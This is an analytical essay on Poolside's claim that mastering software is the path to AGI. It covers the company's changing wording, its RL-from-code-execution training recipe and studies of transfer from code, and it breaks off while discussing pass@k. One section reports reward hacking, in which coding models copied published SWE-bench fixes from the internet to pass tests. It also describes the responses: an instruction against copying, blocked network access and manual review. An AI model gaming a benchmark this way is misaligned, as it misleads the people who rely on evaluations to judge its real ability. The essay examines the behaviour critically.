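# Poolside's claim that the path to AGI runs through software

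## What Poolside claims, and how the claim has changed

Poolside is an American artificial intelligence company that trains its own large language models, chiefly for writing software. Jason Warner and Eiso Kant founded it in April 2023. Their goal from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they argued that the quickest way to reach it was to build an AI that had mastered software development. They and their colleagues have repeated that argument for more than three years, in essays, a funding announcement, a technical report and many interviews. The wording has changed in that time, and the changes affect what would count as evidence for the claim.

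Both founders had worked on code and AI before. In 2015 Kant read a blog post by the researcher Andrej Karpathy on recurrent neural networks, an early kind of language model, and almost overnight refocused his startup on them. The startup, source{d}, spent four or five years working on models that write code. In Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kant said it had about 40 people, $12 million from investors, and a market in which "no one cared". Kant now thinks the team was on the right track and should have kept making its models bigger. Warner joined the code-hosting company GitHub in 2017 and tried to buy source{d}, but Kant declined, as the two recalled at a conference (Kant and Warner, 2025, *AGI*). In its funding announcement, Poolside (2024) credited Warner with incubating GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, as chief technology officer, though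 GitHub's own material from 2017 gave Warner's title as senior vice president of technology. ChatGPT's release in 2022 led the two to return to the idea of starting a company.

AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the score a verifiable reward if it comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a comparison with an exact numeric answer. The attempt takes place in an environment, a sealed-off computer workspace with files, tools and a checker. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools,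 and the harness is the program that gives it those tools and runs it in a loop. Harnesses can be very simple. Kant counted about six tools in Poolside's own, mostly for running commands, writing files and fetching web pages.

### The founding statement

Warner and Kant set out the thesis in *Poolside's journey to AGI*, an essay that serves as the company's vision page. They wrote that they believed "the fastest path to AGI is by mastering software development", by which they meant long projects with many dependent steps. They argued that building such a system requires a model of the world, reasoning, planning and weighing options, so software development "represents a lot of what makes up human intelligence". They also saw a practical benefit, because better software immediately speeds up progress in other fields.

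Warner and Kant then took the largest step in the essay, writing that "Mastering software generalizes to being able to think and reason and plan". They gave no experiment to support this, and it doesn't follow from what comes before it. A task may require people to reason, yet a machine may learn it without gaining any reasoning ability it can use elsewhere. Chess, for example, requires people to plan, but a chess program can plan only chess moves. The founders did qualify the list of technical beliefs further down the page, calling them "strong beliefs, weakly held" and leaving them to be settled by empirical results.

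They planned three steps. Poolside would first assist developers with the most capable AI for software, then let anyone build software, with the AI leading and the person assisting, and finally "generalize these capabilities beyond software to all other fields". The early milestone was to beat general-purpose models with a model devoted entirely to software, which would improve by completing millions of tasks in tens of thousands of real projects. They called the method Reinforcement Learning from Code Execution Feedback (RLCEF), because the score comes from running the model's code.

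The date displayed on the page is wrong. Kant told Latent Space that the essay went up in April 2023 and that a website migration probably changed the date. The date matters for credit because Kant presents the essay as an early bet on RL that, by his account, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not yet made. In November 2024, in Air Street Press' *There is no scaling wall*, Kant already described the document as having been on the website since "day zero" and paraphrased its prediction that all training data would eventually be synthetic. The essay is therefore at least that old, but Kant is the only source for the exact month.

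### Four claims in one

The thesis combines four claims that can be true or false independently. The data claim is that executing code supplies training signal beyond what people have written. Kant described the aim to Air Street Press as getting "web-scaled data" on complex reasoning, in a field where a machine could both generate the data and check it. The transfer claim is that skill learned on software carries over to reasoning and planning in general. As Kant put it in 2026, "the skills transfer, they generalize". The interface claim is that an agent able to write code can do most other digital work through it, and Poolside now calls software a "flexible interface". The sequencing claim is that software should come before other fields because it is useful and makes money early. Kant told the World Economic Forum in an interview that it was the "first major economically valuable capability"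 in which AI would close the gap with people.

The transfer and interface claims are distinct, though easily confused. If training on code left a model no better at judging a legal argument, that would count against transfer. It would not count against the interface claim, because the same model might still reconcile a company's accounts by writing a script that reads the ledgers. Sequencing could hold even if both of the others failed, since revenue from a coding model might fund a different kind of research.

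In the 2023 essay, Warner and Kant rely almost entirely on the transfer and sequencing claims. They set out three steps in order, and their sentence about mastering software plainly states the transfer claim. They also make the data claim, both in the passage on RLCEF and in their stated belief that models need a real environment "in which they can improve through self-play". They never suggest that an AI might do other people's jobs by writing programs.

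### From the fastest path to the flexible interface

In the 2 October 2024 press release announcing a $500 million funding round, Warner predicted that software development would be the "first broad capability where AI will reach and surpass human-level intelligence". This is weaker than the founding claim, because AI could overtake people at programming first without getting any closer to overtaking them at anything else. The release's claim that progress in software carries over to the rest of AI came from an investor, Enrique Salem of Bain Capital Ventures, who said that "advancing AI for software advances all of AI". The release described Poolside as building the most capable AI for software development, while the headline on the company's news page the same day was about raising money "to make progress towards AGI".

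A month later Kant was even more guarded. The investor Nathan Benaich asked him, for Air Street Press, why learning to reason in code should translate to an entirely different domain. Kant called it "an open-ended question" how much would translate. He had a "suspicion" that it would, mentioned early research pointing that way, and said Poolside wanted to gather more experiments during 2025. He then offered "another way" to think about it, asking how much economically valuable work "could actually be expressed as code". Benaich finished the thought, saying the model would write a program to do the work. The interface claim had therefore appeared by late 2024, and Kant introduced it as a second route to generality right after admitting doubt about the first. He also gave a commercial reason for starting with software, which was that Poolside could sell a product as well as build a model.

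Poolside later published a second essay, *poolside's journey to AGI*, under nearly the same title as the vision page. The essay is undated, but Wang, Zinov and colleagues look back in it on two years of research since April 2023, which places it in 2025. They called software engineering "a proxy for general intelligence" and gave a reason that the 2023 essay had barely touched. Software demands broad knowledge, planning and intricate reasoning, yet every experiment can run on a computer, and compilers and tests give the model objective feedback on whether it succeeded. "Proxy" is a more careful word than "path", because training on a proxy in place of the real target is useful only to the extent that progress on one tracks progress on the other. The data claim had become central, but Poolside still argued for transfer. At the RAAIS 2025 conference, according to Air Street Press, Kant said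 that "you can't separate reasoning capabilities from general intelligence", even in a company that was not training a poet or a therapist.

The 2026 texts accompany Laguna, Poolside's current family of models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, published in May 2026, argues that mastering agentic coding (programming by agents) would make autonomous problem solving possible "for all knowledge tasks", because code is "the most general medium for expressing and verifying solutions to structured problems". This argument rests on a property of code, whereas three years earlier Warner and Kant had argued from the mental abilities that programming requires. The word "verifying" corresponds to the data claim, and "expressing" is close to the interface claim. "Structured" is a real restriction, since many problems that people are paid to solve start out with little structure.

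Poolside's target also narrowed. In 2023 the founders expected neural networks to learn "anything and everything at human skill level and beyond", but by 2026 the team was writing about knowledge tasks. The narrower target suits the newer argument, because an agent that acts through software can only do work that is accessible through software.

By July, Poolside had included the software interface in the main statement of its thesis. *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) names agentic coding as the first of the company's two bets and says that the way to intelligence leads through skill at coding and through "the flexible interface that is software". As evidence, it cites agents that work coherently for hours or days, using software to act on their surroundings. Kant gave engineering advice based on the same idea in the Latent Space interview. He called ordinary tool calls "stupid", along with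 the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. He said a model should have a container with the data sources and libraries it needs, and write short programs there, with loops and conditions, instead of choosing among 50 predefined tools.

Kant still claims that reasoning learned from coding transfers to other fields. In the same interview, he said that coding "forces us to solve the hard problems" and that Laguna S 2.1 was great at deep research, although Poolside had never trained it for that. This is a founder's impression of his own product. He also mentioned a good early result on a legal benchmark, but said Poolside had not checked it thoroughly enough to publish. He said that the world's best medical or legal knowledge does not transfer with the reasoning, and that Poolside would add data for such fields once it had reached the frontier in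 coding, so the third step of the 2023 plan needs separate work.

He also described coding as "a path towards AGI", whereas the founding essay called it "the fastest path". The change from "the" to "a" is weak evidence because he was speaking, and Kant insisted that the company had said the same thing since its first day. Some of the other differences may come from the audience, since a press release and a technical report serve different purposes. But the shift towards the interface appears in the technical report, the launch post and the interview, and it makes the thesis easier to satisfy. The thesis now requires only that a large share of valuable work can be done by writing programs, and no longer that coding makes a model better at thinking in general.

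Poolside's view of who would reach AGI changed more openly. Warner said in the 2024 release that "only a handful of companies" would get there, and Kant recalls that Poolside wrote on its early website that it wanted to be first. In 2026 Kant said he would rather live in a world with 100 companies building foundation models (large general models that others can build on) than one with five, even if Poolside were among the five.

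### What Poolside does not claim

Poolside has never said that training on code alone is enough. Warner and Kant wrote in 2023 that "we are not software only" and listed scale, meaning more computing power and more data, among their beliefs. Kant told Air Street Press that people wrongly assume he is "just going to teach the model how to code", when much of the thinking behind a program happens in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues wrote that "human language is special" because it is key to generalization and reasoning, and they expected more computing power to remain essential. Poolside trained each Laguna model on more than 30 trillion tokens of web text, code and synthetic data. In its other bet of July 2026, also about the web, Poolside hopes to use RL to recover the thinking that written text leaves out. Kant also doubts that adding more environments will by itself lead to AGI.

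Given these qualifications, Poolside's thesis could still be right even if a model trained only on code generalized poorly. A Laguna model that did well outside software would not by itself confirm the thesis, because web text and scale went into the model along with the code.

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou's company, Reflection AI, has made a related bet. Sequoia Capital's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence* recounts Antonoglou's earlier work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, an interview published by an investor, Reflection planned to widen its agents' abilities "concentrically" from constrained settings, including coding, web browsing and computer operating systems. Coding was therefore less central to its plan than to Poolside's. Laskin and Kant both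 took from AlphaGo the lesson that learning and search belong together. Laskin also stressed that real tasks often lack a ground truth like the winner of a Go game, and that a clever system may learn to game whatever substitute its makers devise. Kant's response to this problem was to choose software, which he considers one of the richest fields in what he calls "oracles of truth".

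## The argument for code, and how training on execution works

Of the four claims, the data claim has the most explicit argument behind it. Warner and Kant made the case in the 2025 essay they wrote with Wang and Zinov. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. The web's supply of challenging, high-quality text is finite, and most of that text records a result without the reasoning that led to it.
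2. RL produces new data, because a model can keep making attempts and learning from how they turn out.
3. RL can grow large only where tasks are plentiful and varied, and where an automatic check can score them cheaply.
4. Software has such tasks, and compilers, unit tests (small programs that check whether other code behaves correctly) and speed measurements can score them.
5. Software is therefore where RL can scale first.

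Warner and Kant don't state the premise that code is easy to check, but their conclusion depends on it. The argument explains why a company might get further with RL on software than on history, but not why the resulting model would be good at history. That claim, about transfer, needs its own evidence.

Poolside's experience of pre-training gives some support to the premise that text is scarce. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* says that the team had about 27 trillion unique tokens, fewer than each model's training run used, so some text had to be repeated. With M.1, the team found that it was repeating its most valuable sources too often. Poolside's own filters caused part of the shortage. When the team loosened them for XS.2, it recovered roughly 34% of the high-quality documents that the older rules had discarded. It also had language models rewrite existing documents, and this kind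 of synthetic text made up about 13% of XS.2's training mix. A company can therefore get considerably more training text from the finite web without using RL.

A program can check an exact numeric answer to a mathematics problem as easily as it can check code, and Poolside uses such problems in its own RL. Software offers more variety than mathematics, and customers will pay for the result. The argument therefore supports software as one of the best places to start, but the preference for it over mathematics depends partly on the sequencing claim.

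### From a commit to a training task

The founding essay introduced RLCEF in a short passage. Three years later, the technical report gave the recipe in enough detail to follow step by step. After pre-training, the model trains on about 60 billion tokens of broad instruction data. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked examples, mostly of agents writing code, and finally through RL.

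Many of the tasks start as commits, the recorded changes that programmers make to a project. Poolside's pipeline takes the problem statement and a copy of the project from the commit, hides the tests that came with it, and keeps the programmer's change as the reference solution. It then checks that the tests pass with that change, which rules out broken tests, and fail without it, which rules out tests that any answer would satisfy. Poolside also filters by the project's popularity and code quality, and sometimes keeps only one task per project for variety. About 236,000 commits yield between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks.

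That is a high rate of loss for a field whose appeal is that work is easy to check. Poolside can run code from about a million repositories, but it has far fewer tasks with trustworthy checks. By July 2026 Poolside counted 409,000 environments in the training corpus for Laguna S 2.1, including 168,000 for ordinary software engineering and 83,000 for work in a terminal. Real commits were still the largest source of software tasks, with about 38,000 from some 17,000 repositories. In other tasks, the model had to repair deliberately inserted bugs or rebuild deleted files until the tests passed again. Poolside bought some of its tasks from vendors.

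### One attempt and its score

Each attempt takes place in a container, an isolated workspace that the platform discards afterwards. Several thousand containers run at any moment. The model uses the same harness as Poolside's customers to read files, run commands and edit code until it stops or runs out of time.

A fixed series of checks then determines the reward, and the first failed check sets it. A malformed tool call brings a penalty of 0.1, as does making fewer than a minimum number of tool calls, a rule Poolside tuned to discourage the model from stopping before it had verified its work. Running out of time or steps scores 0. An attempt that passes these checks scores 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they don't. A tool call that causes an error also brings a penalty of 0.05, but only on the tokens of that step. For terminal tasks, a script inspects the final state of the container,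 and for mathematics, the answer must match the correct number exactly.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the task may have been easy. Poolside therefore has the model attempt each task several times and compares every attempt with the others. Suppose that attempt $i$ earned reward $R_i$ and that the model wrote $n_i$ tokens in it. Its advantage is its reward minus a baseline:

$$\text{advantage}_i = R_i - \text{baseline}_i, \quad \text{where} \quad \text{baseline}_i = \frac{\sum_{k \neq i} n_k R_k}{\sum_{k \neq i} n_k}.$$

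The baseline is the average reward of the other attempts, with longer attempts counting for more. Because it leaves out the attempt under judgment and weights the rest by length, this is a length-weighted leave-one-out estimate. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a task and two succeed:

| Attempt | Reward | Tokens | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 / 9,000 ≈ 0.44 | 0.56 |
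| 2 | 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 / 7,000 ≈ 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 2,000 | 5,000 / 8,000 ≈ 0.63 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 / 6,000 ≈ 0.17 | 0.83 |

For the first attempt, the other three contain 9,000 tokens, of which 4,000 belong to a success, so the baseline is 0.44 and the advantage is 0.56. Training then makes the tokens of the first and fourth attempts more likely and those of the second and third less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. If all four attempts had been the same length, each success would have had an advantage of 0.67 and each failure −0.67.

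If all four attempts fail the tests, every reward and every baseline is 0, so every advantage is 0. If all four succeed, each advantage is 1 − 1, which is also 0. Either way, the model learns nothing from the test results. Poolside therefore uses earlier attempts by the starting model to estimate how often the model solves each task, and drops the tasks it always or never solves. Poolside samples the rest in proportion to their failure rate, so a task the model solves 10% of the time comes up nine times as often as one it solves 90% of the time.

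The copies of the model that make the attempts lag slightly behind the version in training, because Poolside updates them only every two training steps. The training formula also corrects for this lag by comparing each token's probability under the new and old versions, and caps the ratio at 5 so that a few outdated tokens can't dominate.

The dropped tasks show a limit to the premise that RL makes new data. If the model never solves a problem, it has no successful attempt to learn from, however good the tests are. RL can therefore start only with problems that earlier training has enabled the model to solve at least occasionally.

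Learning from execution works within that range. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used RL to teach models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to improve their code using the results of running it. The models made large gains on competitive programming problems and needed about a tenth as many samples as earlier methods.

But a model may write many thousands of tokens over hundreds of steps and receive only a pass or a fail at the end, with no indication of which step made the difference. In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn from such results by asking them to work out the final value of each variable in a program, which requires following what the code does when it runs. Ordinary pass-or-fail RL improved on the starting model by only about 4%. When they also trained a model to predict those values for its own failed programs, it wrote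 correct code more often than models trained with the comparison methods, by 4.6% on average. They worked mainly with a 7-billion-parameter model, so larger ones may differ. The result partly supports Poolside, because running a program produces far more information than a pass or a fail, but the Laguna recipe uses little of that information directly in the reward.

### How new the new data is

Poolside's picture of RL as a renewable supply of data also needs qualifying, because so much of the process starts with human work. People wrote the projects, the commits and the accompanying tests. Before RL, the model had already learned from trillions of tokens of text, most of it from people. It had also seen this sort of task in fine-tuning, where about three quarters of the material was agentic coding. Much of that came from an open-source "teacher" model whose solutions the Laguna models learned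 to imitate. Kant told Latent Space that learning from another model's output, known as distillation, is one of the industry's "drugs", and that everyone, including Poolside, would go on using it.

RL adds a record of the attempts. A commit preserves the change a programmer settled on, but usually leaves out the wrong guesses that came before it. When a model works on the same problem, the data includes its wrong guesses, the error messages, the eventual correction and whether the result worked. This supplies some of the reasoning that the web leaves out, although the model's route to the answer may be nothing like the programmer's.

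The data claim therefore holds in a limited form. Execution shows which of the model's own attempts succeed, mostly on problems that people have already posed and solved. It takes experiments to find out whether training on that information gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could sometimes do before.

### What the tests miss

A code change that passes the tests may still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain, and it earns the same reward of 1 as an excellent one. A correct solution can also score 0 if the tests depend on a detail of the original fix.

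Poolside found one such gap in training. Companies that deploy a model usually give it standing instructions, for example about which tools it may use or what format to write in. A project's tests don't cover these instructions, and Poolside found that RL tended to make the model worse at following them. The team added extra instructions to the fine-tuning tasks so that the model would train on examples of following them. To measure the result, it had to use another language model as a judge and compare its verdicts with human ones. So even in software, test suites can't check everything customers want from an agent.

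A more serious problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. It appeared in Poolside's evaluations on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which a model must fix real bugs in public projects. Since people have already fixed those bugs, the answers may be online, and Poolside usually lets its models use the internet during evaluations. After each evaluation of Laguna S 2.1, a language-model judge flagged runs that might involve reward hacking. It flagged fewer than 2% of runs early in post-training, but later flagged more than half of those on the SWE-bench tasks.

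When Poolside's staff read the runs, they concluded that the model was doing research, finding the original fix and applying it. They considered this good behaviour in practice, because a coding agent should be able to use a published solution. That is fair for a product, but a benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can work out a fix, and Poolside accepted that the behaviour made the result harder to interpret. It added a short instruction telling the model not to use direct solutions from the internet, and the rate generally fell below 2% again, except on two other benchmarks. The team also checked flagged runs by hand, had expert annotators review every run from one high-scoring evaluation on another benchmark, and published all the final runs.

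Two months earlier, Poolside had found no significant reward hacking in its evaluations of M.1 and XS.2, so the problem appeared as its models became more capable and persistent. Other companies' models have the same problem. Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. With access to those fixes restricted, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

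The worry for the data claim is that the same thing could happen during training. The tests pass whether the model worked out the fix or copied it, so RL would strengthen both habits equally. The flagged runs came from evaluations, but Poolside evidently took the risk in training seriously too, because it blocked parts of the network during RL on S 2.1 to reduce opportunities for reward hacking. An instruction in the prompt would be a weaker defence there, since copying would still be rewarded.

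### Work that has no test

The broadest objection is that much valuable work outside software and mathematics has no automatic check. Nobody can run a test suite on a negotiating strategy or a choice of research topic, and the consequences of either may take years to appear. If RL drives progress mainly where results are easy to check automatically, models could become very good at programming but remain mediocre at much else.

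Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but already see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". In their first evaluations of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. These are early results on one demanding kind of work, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

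Evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research, including tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff thought none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

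Both groups are making a general point about AI, not responding to Poolside. Their evidence is compatible with the data claim that RL will get furthest in software. It counts against the larger thesis, because early success in software may not carry over to other fields. The interface claim is only a partial answer to this. An agent can use code to gather the documents for a legal opinion and format the result, but that doesn't produce a score for whether the advice is sound.

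The first of Poolside's two replies is to learn from agents at work. In the 2025 essay, Warner and Kant expected a growing number of agents on production servers to supplement the sandboxes, sending back test results, records of running programs and measures of how well the software performs for its users. This would make the data more realistic and much more varied. But most of the signals they list still come from software, and all three families of RL tasks in the May 2026 recipe ran in sandboxes.

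The other reply is to "decompress" the web. On this view, a textbook is the compressed product of centuries of discovery and months of its author's thinking, and a model that only predicts the next word misses most of what went into it. Warner and Kant want to use RL to have the model try different lines of thought that might explain a text. They haven't published the method. In principle, the text could serve as the check, without anyone having to write a test, because a good line of thought should make the next passage easier to predict. But several lines of thought can lead to the same sentence, and a model could learn to predict a mistaken argument as readily as a correct one.

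Kant, Poolside's co-founder, now seems to put more hope in this second reply than in building ever more environments, which he described to Latent Space as another of the industry's drugs. Vibhu, one of the hosts, wondered whether every skill would need its own environment, even assembling furniture. Kant said he wasn't sure the path to AGI was just "more environments", and wondered whether the industry needed to go as far with them as it had. He thought models could generalize more from the web if they learned to think earlier in training, and that next-token prediction alone was "not enough". His remarks are the most direct challenge to the data claim from anyone discussing Poolside specifically.

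If a model can learn to reason by explaining ordinary text, a court judgment or a history book might be as useful for training as a software project, and it would matter less that code is easy to check. Poolside said in July 2026 that it was still developing this approach, and it offered Laguna S 2.1 as evidence only for its bet on coding.

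## What controlled experiments show about transfer from code

To test the transfer claim fairly, researchers need to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on code, using tasks unrelated to programming. Models already on the market are unsuitable because they also differ in size, data and training method. Even in a controlled experiment, researchers must choose between keeping the total amount of training data equal, so that the model with code trains on less ordinary text, and keeping the amount of ordinary text equal, so that it trains for longer.

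An early experiment, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with text-only models of 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. The model trained on code did better on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to programming. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) pointed out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that it was also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with about 26.5 billion in the text-only data. The extra data could explain some of the gain.

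### Code in pre-training

Petty and colleagues controlled for this in two ways, using models of 374 million parameters. In one set of runs, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens, and the share of code varied from 0 to 90%. In the other, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of English plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They trained five models from different random starting points for each mixture.

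Code helped most where the answer had a formal structure. One test asked the models to translate English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences that put familiar phrases in new grammatical positions. On those sentences, the trend line for accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code when code replaced text in a fixed amount of training data, and by 16.5 points when code was added without removing text. Arithmetic with large numbers also improved, although with a fixed amount of data it peaked at 40% to 50% code. With more code, the models got worse at general knowledge questions and at working out what a speaker had implied.

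One of the declines is especially hard to reconcile with the transfer claim. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual explanations for why code should help with reasoning, including that code is logically consistent and builds large structures out of small ones. If models learned a general skill at combining familiar parts in new ways, it should help in English too. But training on more code made models worse at rewriting active English sentences in the passive, which also requires combining familiar parts. This happened even when they were trained on the full amount of English, so reduced English training can't fully explain the decline.

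Petty and colleagues then tested a large collection of non-programming tasks. On the multiple-choice tasks, with the total amount of training data fixed, code made the differences between tasks larger than chance would explain (p = 0.0002), and the tasks that benefited most gained significantly (p = 0.006). The average effect was not significant, so their conclusion that code is "on balance helpful" is stronger than this result supports.

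Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, were more optimistic. They trained 64 models at the AI company Cohere, with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with different shares of code. The model trained on 25% code was the best at reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher than the text-only model, but it did 3.4% worse on world knowledge. (These are relative changes, so a 3.4% gain would raise a score of 50 to 51.7.) The model trained on 75% code did 31% worse on world knowledge, and the one trained only on code was also 18.3% worse at reasoning.

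The order of training made a larger difference. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion of mostly ordinary text, scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text. The same order also worked at 2.8 billion parameters. This is probably the best pre-training evidence for Poolside, because code came first and the benefit appeared outside coding, although the model still needed the text.

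Aryabumi and colleagues also found that the quality of the code mattered. When they replaced 10% of the code-only training data with Python problems whose solutions had passed formal verification, reasoning improved by 9%. That fits Poolside's emphasis on code that a machine can check. But in a model that went on to train on text, the gain shrank to about 2%.

Poolside ran a much longer experiment, though its purpose was to find the best mixture of training data for Laguna XS.2. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, the team trained about 60 small models on different mixtures of more than 50 groups of data. It used the results to predict a better mixture, which it compared with a hand-designed one on a model of 3 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. With the predicted mixture, scores were 43% higher on HumanEval+, a test of writing short programs, and 25% higher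 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They were also 5% higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Scores were 6.8% lower on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, and between 0.9% and 1.4% lower on three tests of common sense.

The new mixture changed the amounts of web text, mathematics, synthetic data and code all at once, so nobody can attribute any of these score changes to code alone. MMLU was also one of the scores Poolside had optimized for. The small models were better evidence of what each kind of data did. Curated and synthetic code strongly improved coding, while conversations and knowledge-rich texts improved common sense. If code had improved everything, Poolside would have had less need to balance its data so carefully.

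### Reinforcement learning on software

Poolside's thesis depends more on RL than on pre-training. The experiment closest to it is *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), which applied RL to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using only real software changes.

The training data came from 4.6 million public code repositories, which yielded about 11 million pull requests (proposed changes and the discussion around them). The training problems were bug fixes selected from these pull requests. The model received a bug report and the full contents of the relevant files, reasoned about the problem and wrote a fix. Training ran for 1,600 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or more than 800,000 attempts in total.

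The reward measured how closely the text of a fix resembled the developer's actual change, without running any code. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, except that a fix in the wrong format scored −1. A correct fix written differently could therefore score badly, a weakness that Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They chose this method because many real projects are hard to set up and expensive to run.

For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the same model on worked solutions to problems from the same pull requests, together with general coding and conversation data. They then gave all three models tests outside bug fixing:

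| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using software libraries (two versions) | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| Working out a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Working out a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
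| MMLU | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that RL on software gave the model "generalized reasoning skills", whereas fine-tuning made it worse on average. The first four rows of the table involve programming, so the case for wider transfer depends on mathematics and MMLU. Most of the 10.5-point gain in mathematics came from how answers were formatted. The strict test accepted an answer only in a prescribed format, which the other two models often didn't use. When the researchers also accepted the other common format, the gain fell to 2.8 points, and the fine-tuned model no longer did worse than the original. The MMLU score rose by a third of a point. The abstract lists library use among the improvements, but the scores for library use didn't change.

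So training on software improved the model's mathematics a little and did no visible harm to its general knowledge. That is better than the pre-training studies might have suggested, and in a fairly large model. The model never ran its code, so whatever transferred didn't depend on feedback from execution, which is a separate part of Poolside's argument. The reward also favoured code similar to what a human developer had written, so the experiment can't show that RL on code goes beyond human data.

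Wei and colleagues didn't train another copy with RL on something other than software, which would have shown whether code was special. Other experiments suggest it may not be. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that RL on games improved performance on algebra by 21.8% and on a group of cognition tasks by 13.1%, even though the models saw no algebra or cognition tasks during RL and remained poor at the games. If games can also produce transfer, the case for choosing code has to rest on how useful it is and how many tasks it supplies.

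### How far RL skills travel

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared RL training in six fields. They started with base models (models fresh from pre-training) of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family. They used RL to train separate copies on 3,000 problems from a single field: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, or "simulation" (predicting what a program does without running it). They trained another copy on all 18,000 problems.

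Training on other fields improved the model's performance in mathematics, coding and science. Its performance on logic, tables and simulation improved much less unless it trained on them specifically. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the Qwen models' earlier training included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RL could bring that knowledge out. Training on other fields also raised scores on easy coding and mathematics tests, but had little or no benefit on the hardest ones.

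The simulation result counts most against Poolside's claim. Writing programs seems closely related to predicting their output, yet training on other fields, including coding, barely helped on the hardest prediction test. If a skill doesn't reliably transfer to such a similar task, there is little reason to assume that it transfers to law or medicine. Training on mathematics also seemed to transfer poorly. Two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that other teams had trained with RL mainly on mathematics scored about 1% or less on a logic-grid puzzle, while Cheng and colleagues' own model, which had practised such puzzles, scored 45%.

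Training on a mixture of all six fields worked about as well as training on each field separately, and sometimes better. This weakens the technical case for mastering software before moving on to other fields, but not the commercial case.

A smaller test by Cheng and colleagues is relevant to Poolside's preference for hard problems. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on harder mathematics, its scores rose by about six points on two competition tests but fell from 82.3% to 73.1% on a simple coding test. It is unknown whether training on hard software tasks would have the same side effect on a larger model.

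Whether transfer appears at all can also depend on the starting model. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), coding RL improved an instruction-tuned model's scores on most tests outside coding. A base model sometimes did worse because it picked up the rigid format of code and the scoring program could no longer read its answers. As with *SWE-RL*, part of the apparent change in reasoning was a change in format. Poolside instruction-tunes its models before RL, so the more favourable result is the relevant one.

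*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) studied the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks by varying the training questions and the source of the reward for models of 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. The reward came from either a verifier that checked answers or a reward model that predicted which response people would prefer. RL on ordinary chat, scored by the reward model, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as RL on mathematics with checked answers. But with a verifier, progress on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the training questions were.

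This RL result is the least favourable to Poolside, whose final RL stage uses only verifiable rewards. The experiment didn't include long software tasks, in which an agent might learn to plan or recover from mistakes, so it isn't conclusive. But it doesn't support the idea that a company should start with checkable problems because the benefits will spread to other problems.

### Does RL create new ability?

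If RL only makes a model better at using what it learned from human text, then practice on software can't take it far beyond that text. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

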